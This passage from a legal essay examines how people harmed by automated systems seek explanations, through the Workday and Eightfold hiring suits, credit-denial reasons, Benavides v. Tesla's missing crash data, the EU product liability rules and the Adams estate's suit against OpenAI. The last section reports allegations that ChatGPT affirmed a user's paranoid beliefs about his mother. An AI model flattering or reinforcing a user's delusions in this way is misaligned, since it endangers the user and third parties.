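If Mobley had sued the employers one by one, he would have had only a single rejection to show in each case and no way of knowing which employers had used AI. Lin called Workday the "common denominator" of his applications and compared his rejections to one employer turning down more than a hundred qualified people like him. The agency theory therefore lets an applicant combine rejections that mean little separately and sue the company that stores the data. But it does not help an applicant who cannot name the vendor. Mobley saw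 Workday's platform each time he applied, but an applicant may have no way to notice a scoring tool that runs behind an employer's own form.

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a *collective action*, a lawsuit that people in a similar position can choose to join. The court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". An application counts only if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened it and the result was something other than a recommendation to hire. The employer must also have received that result, unless Workday rejected the applicant automatically. Workday's Candidate Skills Match feature labels applicants "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin thought "low" could qualify and left open whether "good"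 would.

Workday said that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period. Hardly any of these applicants could have known whether they met the definition, so the court's *Order re Opt-In Plan* (2025) set up a way to find out:

1. Applicants list the employers they applied to through Workday.
2. An independent administrator compares their answers with Workday's list of employers that used its AI features, and tells them whether they may join.
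3. Lawyers for both sides then ask the employers what the software had recommended about each person who joined.

The administrator's reply is a crude form of notice. An applicant learns from it that at least one employer on their list had used the AI features, but the order does not require the administrator to say which. To go further, applicants have to let their names be disclosed through the court process to companies where they may still want to work. Workday confirmed that it can look up more useful information, an applicant's Skills Match score, if the employer consents.

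### Workday's answer

In March 2026 Lin rejected Workday's argument that job applicants cannot bring disparate-impact claims about age, as Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. In June she refused to remove the claims under California law, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. On 14 September the plaintiffs also asked her to certify a class action. They allege that the tools disadvantage women, Black people, people over 40 and people with disabilities, as Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026) reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*.

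More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November Workday opposed the class action and asked Lin to break up the existing group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its filings. Workday says that for the overwhelming majority of those who joined, there is no evidence that its AI scored them. It says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data Workday and others handed over contains no ages. It also says that applicants describe the same rejections and silences from nearly 500 employers that had not enabled the disputed features as from the 112 that had. Lin will hear both sides on 9 March 2027.

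The comparison between employers is a good reason to be careful about Mobley's 1:50 a.m. e-mail. An employer can set a form to reject everyone who lacks a required licence, and that rejection would arrive just as quickly without AI. But the comparison does not show that the features had no effect, since it describes what happened to people and not how often. Workday's first point mostly shows how not being told harms applicants. They have to prove that software scored them, and the proof is in records they have never seen.

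### Asking to see the file

The suit against Eightfold avoids this problem because it does not allege discrimination. It relies mainly on the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which Congress wrote for credit bureaus and also applied to background checks on employees. An employer that wants a *consumer report* on an applicant from an outside agency must first tell the applicant in writing and get permission. Before rejecting the applicant because of the report, it must give them a copy and a summary of their rights. The applicant can dispute mistakes, and the agency normally has 30 days to investigate.

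Eightfold scores applicants from 0 to 5 on their likelihood of success, according to the National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026). The plaintiffs say that it compiles data from online sources, including social media profiles, according to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026). They also say it labels people with terms such as "team player" or "introvert" before anyone reads their applications. If the results are consumer reports, Eightfold and its customers should have been following the Act all along. Kistler told The New York Times, "They're not giving me any feedback, so I can't address the issue," as quoted in LegalReader's *Job-Seekers Sue Eightfold AI for “Gatekeeping” Resumes* (2026).

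Eightfold replies that it makes software and is not a reporting agency. It argues that the Act does not cover software that analyses what applicants themselves provide, for an employer's internal use (summarised in MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026)). Much therefore depends on where the data comes from. A program that only compares a CV with a job advert resembles a recruiter's calculator, while a company that gathers facts about people elsewhere and sells employers an assessment of them is much closer to a credit bureau. The plaintiffs filed in a California state court in January 2026. By late April the case was in federal court, where Eightfold had asked the judge to dismiss it.

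Even a win would give applicants limited help. They could correct a wrong employment date, but would probably struggle to disprove a label such as "introvert". The Act also lets an agency leave "risk scores or predictors" out of the file it discloses on request. To see a score, applicants would therefore depend on the employer's duty to give them the report before rejecting them. Neither that duty nor the agency's includes explaining how the score was produced.

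### The reasons a lender must give

American law does require a stated reason when a lender refuses credit. Congress added this duty in 1976 to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and Regulation B sets out the details. A lender normally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. It is not enough to say that she failed to reach the required score. A typical notice, slightly shortened, might read:

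> We are unable to approve your application for a $10,000 loan. The principal reasons are your length of employment and the number of recent inquiries on your credit bureau report. We used a report from the credit bureau named below, which did not make this decision and cannot tell you the reasons for it. You may ask for a free copy of your report within 60 days and dispute anything inaccurate.

If the lender used a credit score, the notice must include the score too. But the applicant doesn't learn how long she should have been in her job, how many inquiries were too many, or whether fixing one of these would have been enough. The notice doesn't have to mention that software made the decision. The official commentary on Regulation B says lenders need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so "length of residence" is enough. The reasons must be the real ones, even if they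 look odd to the applicant.

With a points-based scorecard, it is less obvious than it sounds which reasons are the principal ones. The commentary accepts several methods. A lender can compare the applicant with people who only just passed, or with all applicants, and report the factors on which she fell furthest short. Suppose she scored as follows:

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
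|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 32 | 2 | 48 | 18 |
| Payment history | 20 | 35 | 15 | 30 | 10 |
| Time in job | 5 | 12 | 7 | 10 | 5 |

Her main problem is payment history under the first comparison and income under the second. Both answers are honest and lawful, but they would lead her to do different things. More complex models may have no fixed points to subtract, so the lender has to estimate which factors mattered, and the estimate can be wrong.

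In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, said that a lender may not use a model too complex to yield specific reasons. It said in a 2023 circular that ticking the nearest box on the sample form is not enough if the box does not reflect the real reason. In 2024 it issued a third, saying that the Fair Credit Reporting Act can cover algorithmic scores of workers, which is close to Kistler's theory. The bureau withdrew all three in May 2025. Lenders still owe specific and accurate reasons, because that duty comes from the statute and the regulation, but applicants lost an official reading to cite against a lender that interprets the duty more loosely.

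### What Colorado and California add

From 1 January 2027, two states will extend something like the credit model to jobs and housing. Colorado's SB 26-189, passed in May 2026, replaces a broader 2024 AI law that never took effect. It covers automated technology that materially influences an important decision about a person. Deployers must tell people that they use the technology. After an adverse outcome, deployers have 30 days to describe in plain language the decision and the technology's part in it. The person can then ask to correct wrong personal data and to have a human reconsider the decision. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so an applicant cannot sue over a useless description.

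California's privacy agency has issued rules requiring a business to give notice before using automated decision-making technology for a significant decision. On request, the business must also explain the purpose, the outcome and enough of the logic for the person to understand how the system processed their data. This is closer to the European right to an explanation than an American credit notice is, though the business may withhold trade secrets. The rules apply only where the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so an employer owes no explanation under them if its recruiters actually review the output and can overrule it. Workday says that recruiters make the decisions. If that is true, many of its customers would fall outside California's rules but perhaps not Colorado's.

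Separate California employment rules, in force since October 2025, may do more for people like Mobley. They count a company that screens applicants for an employer as the employer's agent, even if it uses an automated system to do so. They also require employers to keep the data from such systems for four years, so that it is available if an applicant sues.

The applicant who was refused the flat could try either state's new law, since both cover housing, although a small landlord would fall below California's size thresholds. The neighbour could use neither law, because nobody made a decision about him.

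### Whether short reasons help

There is little direct evidence on whether a stated reason such as "length of employment" helps the person who reads it. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020) give some reasons to doubt that it does in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*. Such explanations assume that a factor corresponds to something a person can change, that changing it won't make something else worse, and that the model will stay the same in the meantime. Someone who changes jobs to raise her income, for example, resets her length of employment to zero.

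The evidence is better for letting people see their files. In a study that the Federal Trade Commission reported to Congress in 2012, 1,001 people checked their credit reports with expert help. About a quarter found a mistake that might matter, and credit bureaus changed the reports of about one in five participants after they complained. Seeing a score can also help a little. *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2021) describes an experiment with more than 400,000 student-loan borrowers. Those who received messages that they could view their credit score were less likely to have overdue accounts a year later and had slightly higher scores. These were existing borrowers, though, not people whom a lender had just refused.

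A short reason probably helps most when people can use it to know where to look in a file they are entitled to see. "Number of recent inquiries" is useful to someone who can get her credit report and find three inquiries she never authorised. Job applicants mostly have no such file, so a rejection marked "skills match: low" would leave them guessing which skill the software had missed. A hundred such e-mails would still have helped Mobley by showing him, and later the court, which employers had used the software to score him.

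## A bystander killed in a Tesla Autopilot crash: explanation through a lawsuit

The rights to an explanation in data, credit and employment law apply to decisions about a person, so they don't help a pedestrian hit by a car. Her main legal route to an explanation is to sue. By suing, the plaintiffs in *Benavides v. Tesla* eventually obtained a detailed record of what a partly automated car had detected before it killed someone. But they had to recover the record themselves, five and a half years after the crash, because Tesla told them it did not have it.

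### The crash on Card Sound Road

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S near his home in Key Largo, Florida. He had switched on Autopilot, which steers a car within its lane and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. Autopilot was limited to 45 mph there, so McGee pressed the accelerator and drove at 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran the stop sign at the T-junction where the road ended and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died. Her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

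McGee was the principal, and Tesla was the developer. Autopilot is a borderline AI agent because the driver is supposed to supervise it constantly, but Benavides and Angulo were clearly bystanders. Marquette University Law School noted that this was the first such case in which the victim was a third party.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts both sides accepted. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but gave no audible warning and did not use its emergency brakes. About 1.65 seconds before the impact, Autopilot shut off and displayed a visual alert but no reason.

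McGee told the police that night that he had looked down for his phone and run the stop sign, so the victims' families had an honest explanation of his part almost at once. But they did not know why the car had not responded after detecting a person in front of it.

### Five and a half years to find a file

Thadani and Siddiqui, in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, traced the missing data through court records and interviews. Right after the crash, the car uploaded its data to Tesla in a file called a *collision snapshot*. Tesla's system confirmed receipt, and the car then marked its own copy for deletion, which is standard practice. According to testimony from Tesla's Autopilot team, somebody at the company probably took "affirmative action to delete" the central copy as well. If so, the attempt failed, since Tesla later admitted that the data had been on its servers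 all along.

About two months after the crash, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator took the car's media unit and its Autopilot computer to a Tesla service centre. One of Tesla's lawyers had arranged the visit. A technician copied some data onto the investigator's thumb drive and told him the data was corrupted. The technician later testified that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot. Tesla withdrew this testimony after it found evidence that the computer had transmitted data during the visit.

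Naibel's sister, Neima Benavides, sued Tesla in April 2021, and Angulo sued in 2022. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) describes what Tesla told them. In May 2023 they asked for the crash data and an *augmented video*, which shows what the car's systems were detecting and doing. Tesla handed over forward-facing camera footage and some diagnostic logs, but said it could not find a snapshot. It had searched its servers for the Autopilot computer's ID and the trip's ID, found neither, and concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot. In May 2024 it told the court that it had no more log data.

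That summer the plaintiffs got both units back from the Highway Patrol. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. A hacker known online as greentheonly, who was advising the plaintiffs, objected because a running computer can update itself and overwrite evidence. After a long argument, Tesla agreed to let him retrieve the data himself. In October 2024 he opened a forensic copy of the computer's contents and within minutes found the missing data and confirmation that Tesla had received it. He made the augmented video over the next few days.

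The plaintiffs asked Judge Beth Bloom to enter judgment in their favour, or at least to treat it as established that Autopilot was defective. In April 2025 she refused both requests. She found that Tesla had been negligent but was not persuaded that it had withheld the data wilfully or tried to destroy evidence. By then the plaintiffs also had everything they had asked for, and the trial was still three months away. She ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs from the dispute over the snapshot and the video.

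Bloom had read the depositions, so her finding deserves respect, but she applied what she called an "exceptionally high" standard for bad faith, so the result is better described as "not proved" than "innocent". Whether there was bad faith made little difference to Angulo while he waited, since an honest but careless search kept the data from him just as a cover-up would have.

### What the data showed

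In the augmented video, the car detects the Tahoe at about 170 feet and a pedestrian at about 116 feet, then plans a path straight through the Tahoe. At 62 mph, these detections came roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact. A car braking hard on a dry road needs about 160 feet to stop from that speed. Full braking when the car detected the Tahoe might just have avoided the collision, while waiting until it detected the pedestrian would only have made the impact less violent. The plaintiffs also argued that other log data showed the radar detecting the Tahoe from more than 350 feet away, which would have left nearly four seconds.

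Both sides wanted the jury to see the video. Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, said it proved that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching. McGee agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds, away. The plaintiffs' lawyer said the video showed a car failing to warn its driver that the road was about to end.

The snapshot was an excellent record, but it did not settle why the car had not braked. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the emergency braking. Tesla also said that no car in 2019 would have braked for a vehicle parked off the road. One of the plaintiffs' own experts never firmly concluded that the emergency brakes should have come on.

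Other evidence was more useful for deciding whether Tesla was at fault. In the three months McGee had owned the car, it had recorded 23 "strikeouts" against him for not paying attention. He would often pull over, put the car into Park and back into Drive, and carry on with Autopilot. Tesla recorded this but did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot. The owner's manual said that Autopilot's steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet Tesla let drivers use it on roads like this one. A court could ask the people who made that choice for their reasons.

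An ordinary crash recorder would have shown much less. Most new cars have an *event data recorder*, which saves a few seconds of data such as speed, braking and accelerator position when the car crashes. McGee's recorder would have shown a driver doing 62 mph who braked too late or not at all, which fits Tesla's account. It would not have shown that the car had detected a pedestrian.

These recorders also weren't designed with bystanders in mind. Under a 2015 US law, the data belongs to the car's owner or lessee, and other people generally need the owner's consent or a court order to get it. The EU has required recorders in all new cars since July 2024, but its rules provide for giving the data to authorities for accident research, without identifying the car or its owner.

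### Tesla's account and the jury's answer

In its August 2025 motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) called the crash a tragedy that was "entirely the doing" of a reckless driver. It said McGee was speeding in the dark, had never read the manual, ignored the car's alerts and kept his foot on the accelerator. Tesla argued that its car met or exceeded industry standards and that nobody could name a 2019 car with all the features the plaintiffs wanted. It also argued that if carmakers had to pay whenever somebody misused a safety feature, they would offer fewer safety features and more people would die. Smith told Thadani and Siddiqui that the company had been "clumsy" with the data but had done nothing improper, and he told the jury that Tesla would never have hidden evidence that helped its own case.

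On 1 August 2025 the jury put 67% of the blame on McGee and 33% on Tesla (Reuters, *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash*, 2025). It set compensation at $129 million, which made Tesla's 33% share about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. McGee was not a defendant because he had already settled.

The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have limited where Autopilot worked, monitored drivers better, made the car brake for hazards outside its lane, and given clearer warnings. The jury did not have to give reasons for its verdict, so Marquette University Law School could only infer that it accepted the arguments about road limits and driver monitoring. A family can therefore get an authoritative finding that a company was at fault without learning which of its choices was wrong.

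It is also unclear what the punitive damages were for. According to Tesla, Bloom ruled that the company's handling of the data could not justify punitive damages, but let the plaintiffs argue that it showed "consciousness of guilt" about the alleged defects. One of the plaintiffs' experts told the press that she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up. If she was right, the jury punished Tesla partly for failing to account for itself, which the law did not allow.

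Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 and said the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla has appealed to the federal appeals court in Atlanta. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) supports Tesla and argues that the verdict would turn manufacturers into insurers of anyone hurt by their products. Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also sided with Tesla, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The states want the court to cap punitive damages at three times Tesla's share of the compensation if it upholds the verdict, which would reduce the total from $243 million to about $170 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in July.

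### No general duty to explain

Tort law required Tesla to sell a reasonably safe car and to pay for the harm if it didn't, but not to tell Angulo why the car had hit him. Common-law courts are generally reluctant to make people help others, and anyone who explains an accident may be supplying evidence against themselves.

Legislatures have added some narrow duties. A driver in Florida who injures someone must stop and give their name, address and registration, which is a form of notice. Hospitals in England must tell patients about serious harm from their treatment, explain what they know and apologise. This duty is much closer to what the Benavides family wanted, but it covers only the hospital's own patients. No comparable general duty applies to a company whose software injures a passer-by.

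Instead, American plaintiffs get *discovery*, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. They can demand documents, send the company written questions and examine its engineers under oath. CK could demand far less from the firm that scored her. But plaintiffs must first know whom to sue and allege enough facts to make the claim plausible, and then they must know what to ask for. A family that had never heard of collision snapshots might have accepted the forward-camera footage and gone to trial without the rest.

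A company can also hand over documents without explaining them. Electrek reported that, in a different suit, a judge found Tesla had produced about 123,000 pages of "virtually useless" documents four days before a hearing on whether to penalise it. According to Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit*, another Florida family says Tesla repeatedly refused to hand over records of impact tests on the underside of its cars.

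### The price of settling

Most victims never get to trial. Angulo and Neima Benavides told Thadani and Siddiqui that they had turned down a confidential settlement from Tesla for "a lot of money" because they wanted the public to know what had happened. Tesla rejected an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Electrek (2026).

Other cases have settled since. Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez died in 2023 when the Tesla he was driving, with Autopilot on, hit a fire engine. His family's case ended in a confidential settlement shortly before a jury could hear it, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). The report also mentions a June 2026 settlement over a pedestrian's death involving Tesla's more advanced Full Self-Driving system.

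Settling is often sensible, especially for someone who has large medical bills and cannot wait six years. But a family that settles early usually gives up the chance to see the company's documents. A family that settles late may already have seen them, but confidentiality terms can stop it from discussing what it learned. Either way, the next victim has to start again. The company can therefore buy victims' silence, and it has the strongest reason to do so when their evidence would be most damaging.

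A public investigation avoids this problem because nobody can pay to end it. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency, investigated a Texas crash in which a Tesla hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. It found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Her family could learn this without suing anyone. But the agency chooses which road crashes to investigate and takes on very few. By law, nobody can use its reports as evidence in a suit for damages.

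### When the accident speaks for itself

Courts have long had ways to help a victim who cannot find out what happened. In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window in Liverpool onto a man in the street. He could not say what anybody inside had done wrong. The judges held that barrels do not normally fall out of warehouses unless somebody is careless, so it was up to the owner to show otherwise. Lawyers call this *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself". It traditionally has three conditions:

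1. The accident is of a kind that does not ordinarily happen without negligence.
2. The defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused it.
3. The victim did not contribute to it.

In most American states, a jury may then infer negligence but does not have to.

Benavides and Angulo would easily have met the third condition but failed the second, because McGee and Autopilot were controlling the car together and McGee had admitted he wasn't looking. Other drivers had run the stop sign at the same junction without Autopilot. Anyone who had to infer the cause from the accident alone would have blamed the driver. The rule should work much better against the operator of a car with nobody at the wheel. If such a car hits a parked vehicle in clear weather, the company controls the car, the software and all the data.

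Courts sometimes go further when several people were in control. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a California patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and could not know which of the doctors and nurses was responsible. The state's supreme court let him proceed against all of them and said they could be called on to explain their conduct, which is about as close as tort law comes to a duty to explain. At the new trial, the staff said they had seen nothing that could have caused the injury. The judge found them liable anyway, and Ybarra won damages without ever learning how his shoulder was injured.

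The neighbour whose water the landlord's agent cut off is in a similar position, because the landlord, the software firm and the plumber could each blame the others. But courts have mostly limited *Ybarra* to cases involving unconscious patients and the people looking after them.

Missing records can also shift the burden of proof. In *Valcin* (1987), Florida's supreme court held that if a hospital negligently fails to keep a record of an operation, and the patient cannot prove her case without it, the hospital must prove that it was not negligent. This rule protects victims well when they can show that a record should exist. But like *res ipsa loquitur*, it helps victims who lack an explanation without giving them one.

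### The EU's new product liability rules

Claimants in most of continental Europe have never had anything like American discovery. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) gives them a limited version of it and also shifts burdens of proof. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. If a country misses the deadline, a victim there normally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company. They would have to persuade a court to read existing law in line with the directive, or claim compensation from the state for its delay.

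The directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products whether or not they were negligent, and it expressly counts software as a product. It covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files. Bystanders can claim on the same terms as buyers.

Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The court can also require a party to present its evidence in an easily accessible and understandable way, if the cost and effort are proportionate. A company whose log only its engineers can read may therefore have to make it readable, which would bring the log slightly closer to an explanation.

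Article 10 leaves the claimant with the job of proving the defect, the damage and the link between them, but tells courts to presume parts of this in some situations:

- The court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
- It presumes that the defect caused the damage if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect.
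- It presumes a defect, causation or both if technical or scientific complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure, and the claimant shows that they are likely.

The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

### The Florida crash under the directive

The directive would not apply to McGee's car, because it covers only products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. Suppose the same crash happens in Spain in 2028, with a new car and the same missing file.

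| | What happened in Florida | What the directive provides |
|---|---|---|
| The snapshot | The plaintiffs asked for it in 2023 and recovered it themselves in 2024 | A court can order Tesla to disclose it, perhaps as a video |
| Failure to produce it | Tesla paid the plaintiffs' costs | The court presumes that the car was defective |
| The driver's fault | Tesla owed 33% of the compensation | Tesla owes the victims all of it, but may be able to recover some from the driver |
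| Punishment | $200 million | None |

The plaintiffs could probably show a plausible claim from the police report, since Autopilot was on, the car didn't brake and the manual advised against using the system on such roads. If Tesla then failed to produce the snapshot, the wording of Article 10 would not require the plaintiffs to prove bad faith. In Florida, Bloom refused to treat the defect as established largely because the plaintiffs could not prove bad faith.

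But the Florida case exposes a weakness in this presumption. Tesla said the car had never sent the file. A Spanish judge who believed this would have no reason to think Tesla was failing to disclose anything. Recovering the file in Florida required the car's own computer, which had been preserved in police storage, and a hacker who knew where to look. The hacker, Greentheonly, told Thadani and Siddiqui that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today because Tesla has tightened its controls.

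Without that presumption, the case would be harder, because failing to brake while the driver is pressing the accelerator is not obviously a malfunction. The plaintiffs could argue that the technology is too complex for them to prove a defect, but they would still have to show that a defect was likely. Tesla would reply that McGee would have crashed in any car. Its argument that no competitor did better in 2019 might count for less, because the directive's defence is for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, which is different from following industry custom. After a fatal crash in 2016, the National Transportation Safety Board had recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

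The plaintiffs might win and still not get an explanation. If the evidence would hurt a company more than the presumption does, the company may prefer to say nothing, lose and pay. The directive makes silence expensive but doesn't prevent it. But a company whose records would clear it now has a good reason to keep them and be able to find them.

### The AI directive that the EU dropped

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in September 2022, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Injured bystanders like Angulo lost relatively little from the withdrawal, since the product rules cover them without requiring proof of fault.

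The proposal would have helped people whose harm falls outside the product rules. It covered fault-based claims, including claims against deployers, and could have applied to discrimination or purely financial loss where national law compensates for them. For high-risk AI systems, it would also have let people seek evidence before suing. Someone who suspected that a credit-scoring system had discriminated against her could have asked the company for evidence, and gone to court for a disclosure order if it refused. Article 9 of the product directive helps only people who have already sued, so they have to take on the cost and risk of a lawsuit before they know whether they have a case.

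The proposal would also have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused what an AI system did or failed to do. This might have given the neighbour an argument against the landlord, which he lacks under the product directive because two days without water is neither an injury nor damage to property. But he would first have had to prove that the landlord was at fault. The proposal would not have helped him get the booking records he needed to prove it, because an agent that books plumbers was not on the high-risk list.

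## A killing after chatbot conversations: the user's privacy against the victim's family

Tesla's crash data described a car and a stretch of road, so releasing it exposed little of anyone's private life. In a more recent case, a man killed his mother after talking with ChatGPT over several months. His conversations might explain her death, and the people representing her want to read them.

### What the suit alleges

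In early August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. She was 83 and had never used ChatGPT. In December her estate sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, along with its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its partner Microsoft. According to *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025), it was the first suit to tie a chatbot to a homicide.

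The estate alleges that ChatGPT reinforced Soelberg's paranoid beliefs and directed them at his mother. It says the chatbot told him that she was watching him and that her printer was a surveillance device, and never suggested that he see a mental health professional. The estate blames the product's design, and Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* quotes its claim that OpenAI stopped requiring ChatGPT to reject users' false premises. No court has yet tested these allegations.

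Some of the chats are public because Soelberg posted hours of videos of himself scrolling through them. In those chats, the chatbot tells him that he is not mentally ill and agrees that people are conspiring against him. Collins and colleagues report that the public chats contain no specific conversation about killing his mother or himself. OpenAI has the rest, and the suit says the company declined to give the estate the full history. In its public statement, OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and described its work on recognising distress, but did not address the merits.

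The case has moved slowly. In February 2026, the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) joined it with 11 others, a move OpenAI supported and the estate opposed. The order paused all 12 cases and barred new motions about evidence until a trial judge took over, though the two sides still had to discuss outstanding requests in good faith. In the latest reported step, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs on 4 August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

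Most of the other plaintiffs are users or users' families, who may want to keep their own or their relatives' chats sealed. Adams's estate, however, needs access to someone else's chats.

### A person did the killing

In the earlier cases, a system scored, flagged or hit someone. Here, the chatbot's user, Soelberg, killed Adams. ChatGPT was barely an AI agent in these conversations, since it only talked. Soelberg was its principal, and Adams was a bystander.

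This makes damages harder to win. The estate has to show that OpenAI's fault caused the death, and another person's deliberate crime can defeat that claim unless the company should have foreseen a crime of that kind. OpenAI is already making a similar argument in a Florida suit over a 2025 university shooting. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it had no way of knowing the gunman's plans and no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him.

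The claim to an explanation needs less proof. If serious signs of a wrong are enough to give someone standing to ask, Soelberg's videos provide them. ChatGPT may have made no difference, but the family cannot learn even that from Soelberg, who is dead. McGee, the Tesla driver, told the police on the night of the crash that he had been looking for his phone. In Soelberg's case, the chat log is the closest substitute for such an account.

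Still, because a person committed the killing, OpenAI can explain only part of what happened. It can say how ChatGPT replied to Soelberg, whether any safeguard was triggered, and why it designed the product as it did, but not why he killed his mother. Companies that make notebooks and phones aren't expected to explain murders by people who used them. ChatGPT is different because it replied to Soelberg, so the family has a stronger claim to an explanation of those replies than of what he typed.

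Soelberg's estate is also suing OpenAI in federal court over his suicide. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause that case in favour of the state one. According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, he reasoned that, for a company, knowing that a user might harm himself may differ from knowing that he might harm someone else. Adams's estate therefore has to find out what OpenAI knew about the danger to outsiders, and some of that evidence could be in other users' chats.

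### The case for keeping the chats private

Many people tell chatbots things they would not tell a friend. In June 2025, Sam Altman proposed a legal privilege for such conversations, according to VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order*. A privilege lets people keep certain communications out of court even when they are relevant. Altman said talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor.

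The usual argument for a privilege is that people who fear exposure say less. Someone who keeps quiet about violent thoughts cannot be steered towards help, so disclosing the logs after one killing might make another more likely. This is a guess about behaviour, but American law already relies on it to protect what patients tell their therapists.

The Supreme Court's decision in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996) is uncomfortably close to the Adams case. Mary Lu Redmond, an Illinois police officer, shot a man dead and then went to a counsellor. The man's family sued her and asked for the counsellor's notes. The Court held that the notes were privileged. It refused to let judges weigh the patient's privacy against the need for evidence case by case, because patients could not rely on such an uncertain privilege.

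The family in *Jaffee* had the same need as Adams's estate and lost. But Redmond's counselling began after the shooting, so it could not have contributed to it. If her counsellor had spent months beforehand telling her that the man she shot was her enemy, which is roughly what the estate alleges ChatGPT did with its user, the notes would have been evidence of the counsellor's conduct as well as Redmond's thoughts.

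The therapist's privilege also belongs to the patient. Under a similar AI privilege, OpenAI could not keep chats secret for its own benefit, and the decision whether to disclose them would presumably pass to Soelberg's estate, which is suing over them. In California, patients who make their mental condition an issue in a lawsuit lose the privilege for communications relevant to that condition. Soelberg had also published many of the chats. His privacy is therefore a weak reason to keep the log from Adams's estate, and the Adams case is easier than it first looks.

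The case is harder when the user is alive and has published nothing. Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026), filed for a stalking victim called Jane Doe, alleges that OpenAI flagged her stalker's account as dangerous and then restored it. He had been arrested and was due for release, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*. Disclosure could harm him more than it could a dead user, but Doe also has more to gain from it because she needs to know whether she is still in danger.

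### The case for disclosure

OpenAI can read and interpret the whole chat history, and the victim's family cannot check its interpretation. OpenAI used such a history to defend itself in the case of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide. It said that a "full reading" showed that ChatGPT had not caused his death and had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). If a company can use the full history in its defense, the other side needs to read it too, because the number of referrals means little to someone who cannot see what the chatbot wrote in between.

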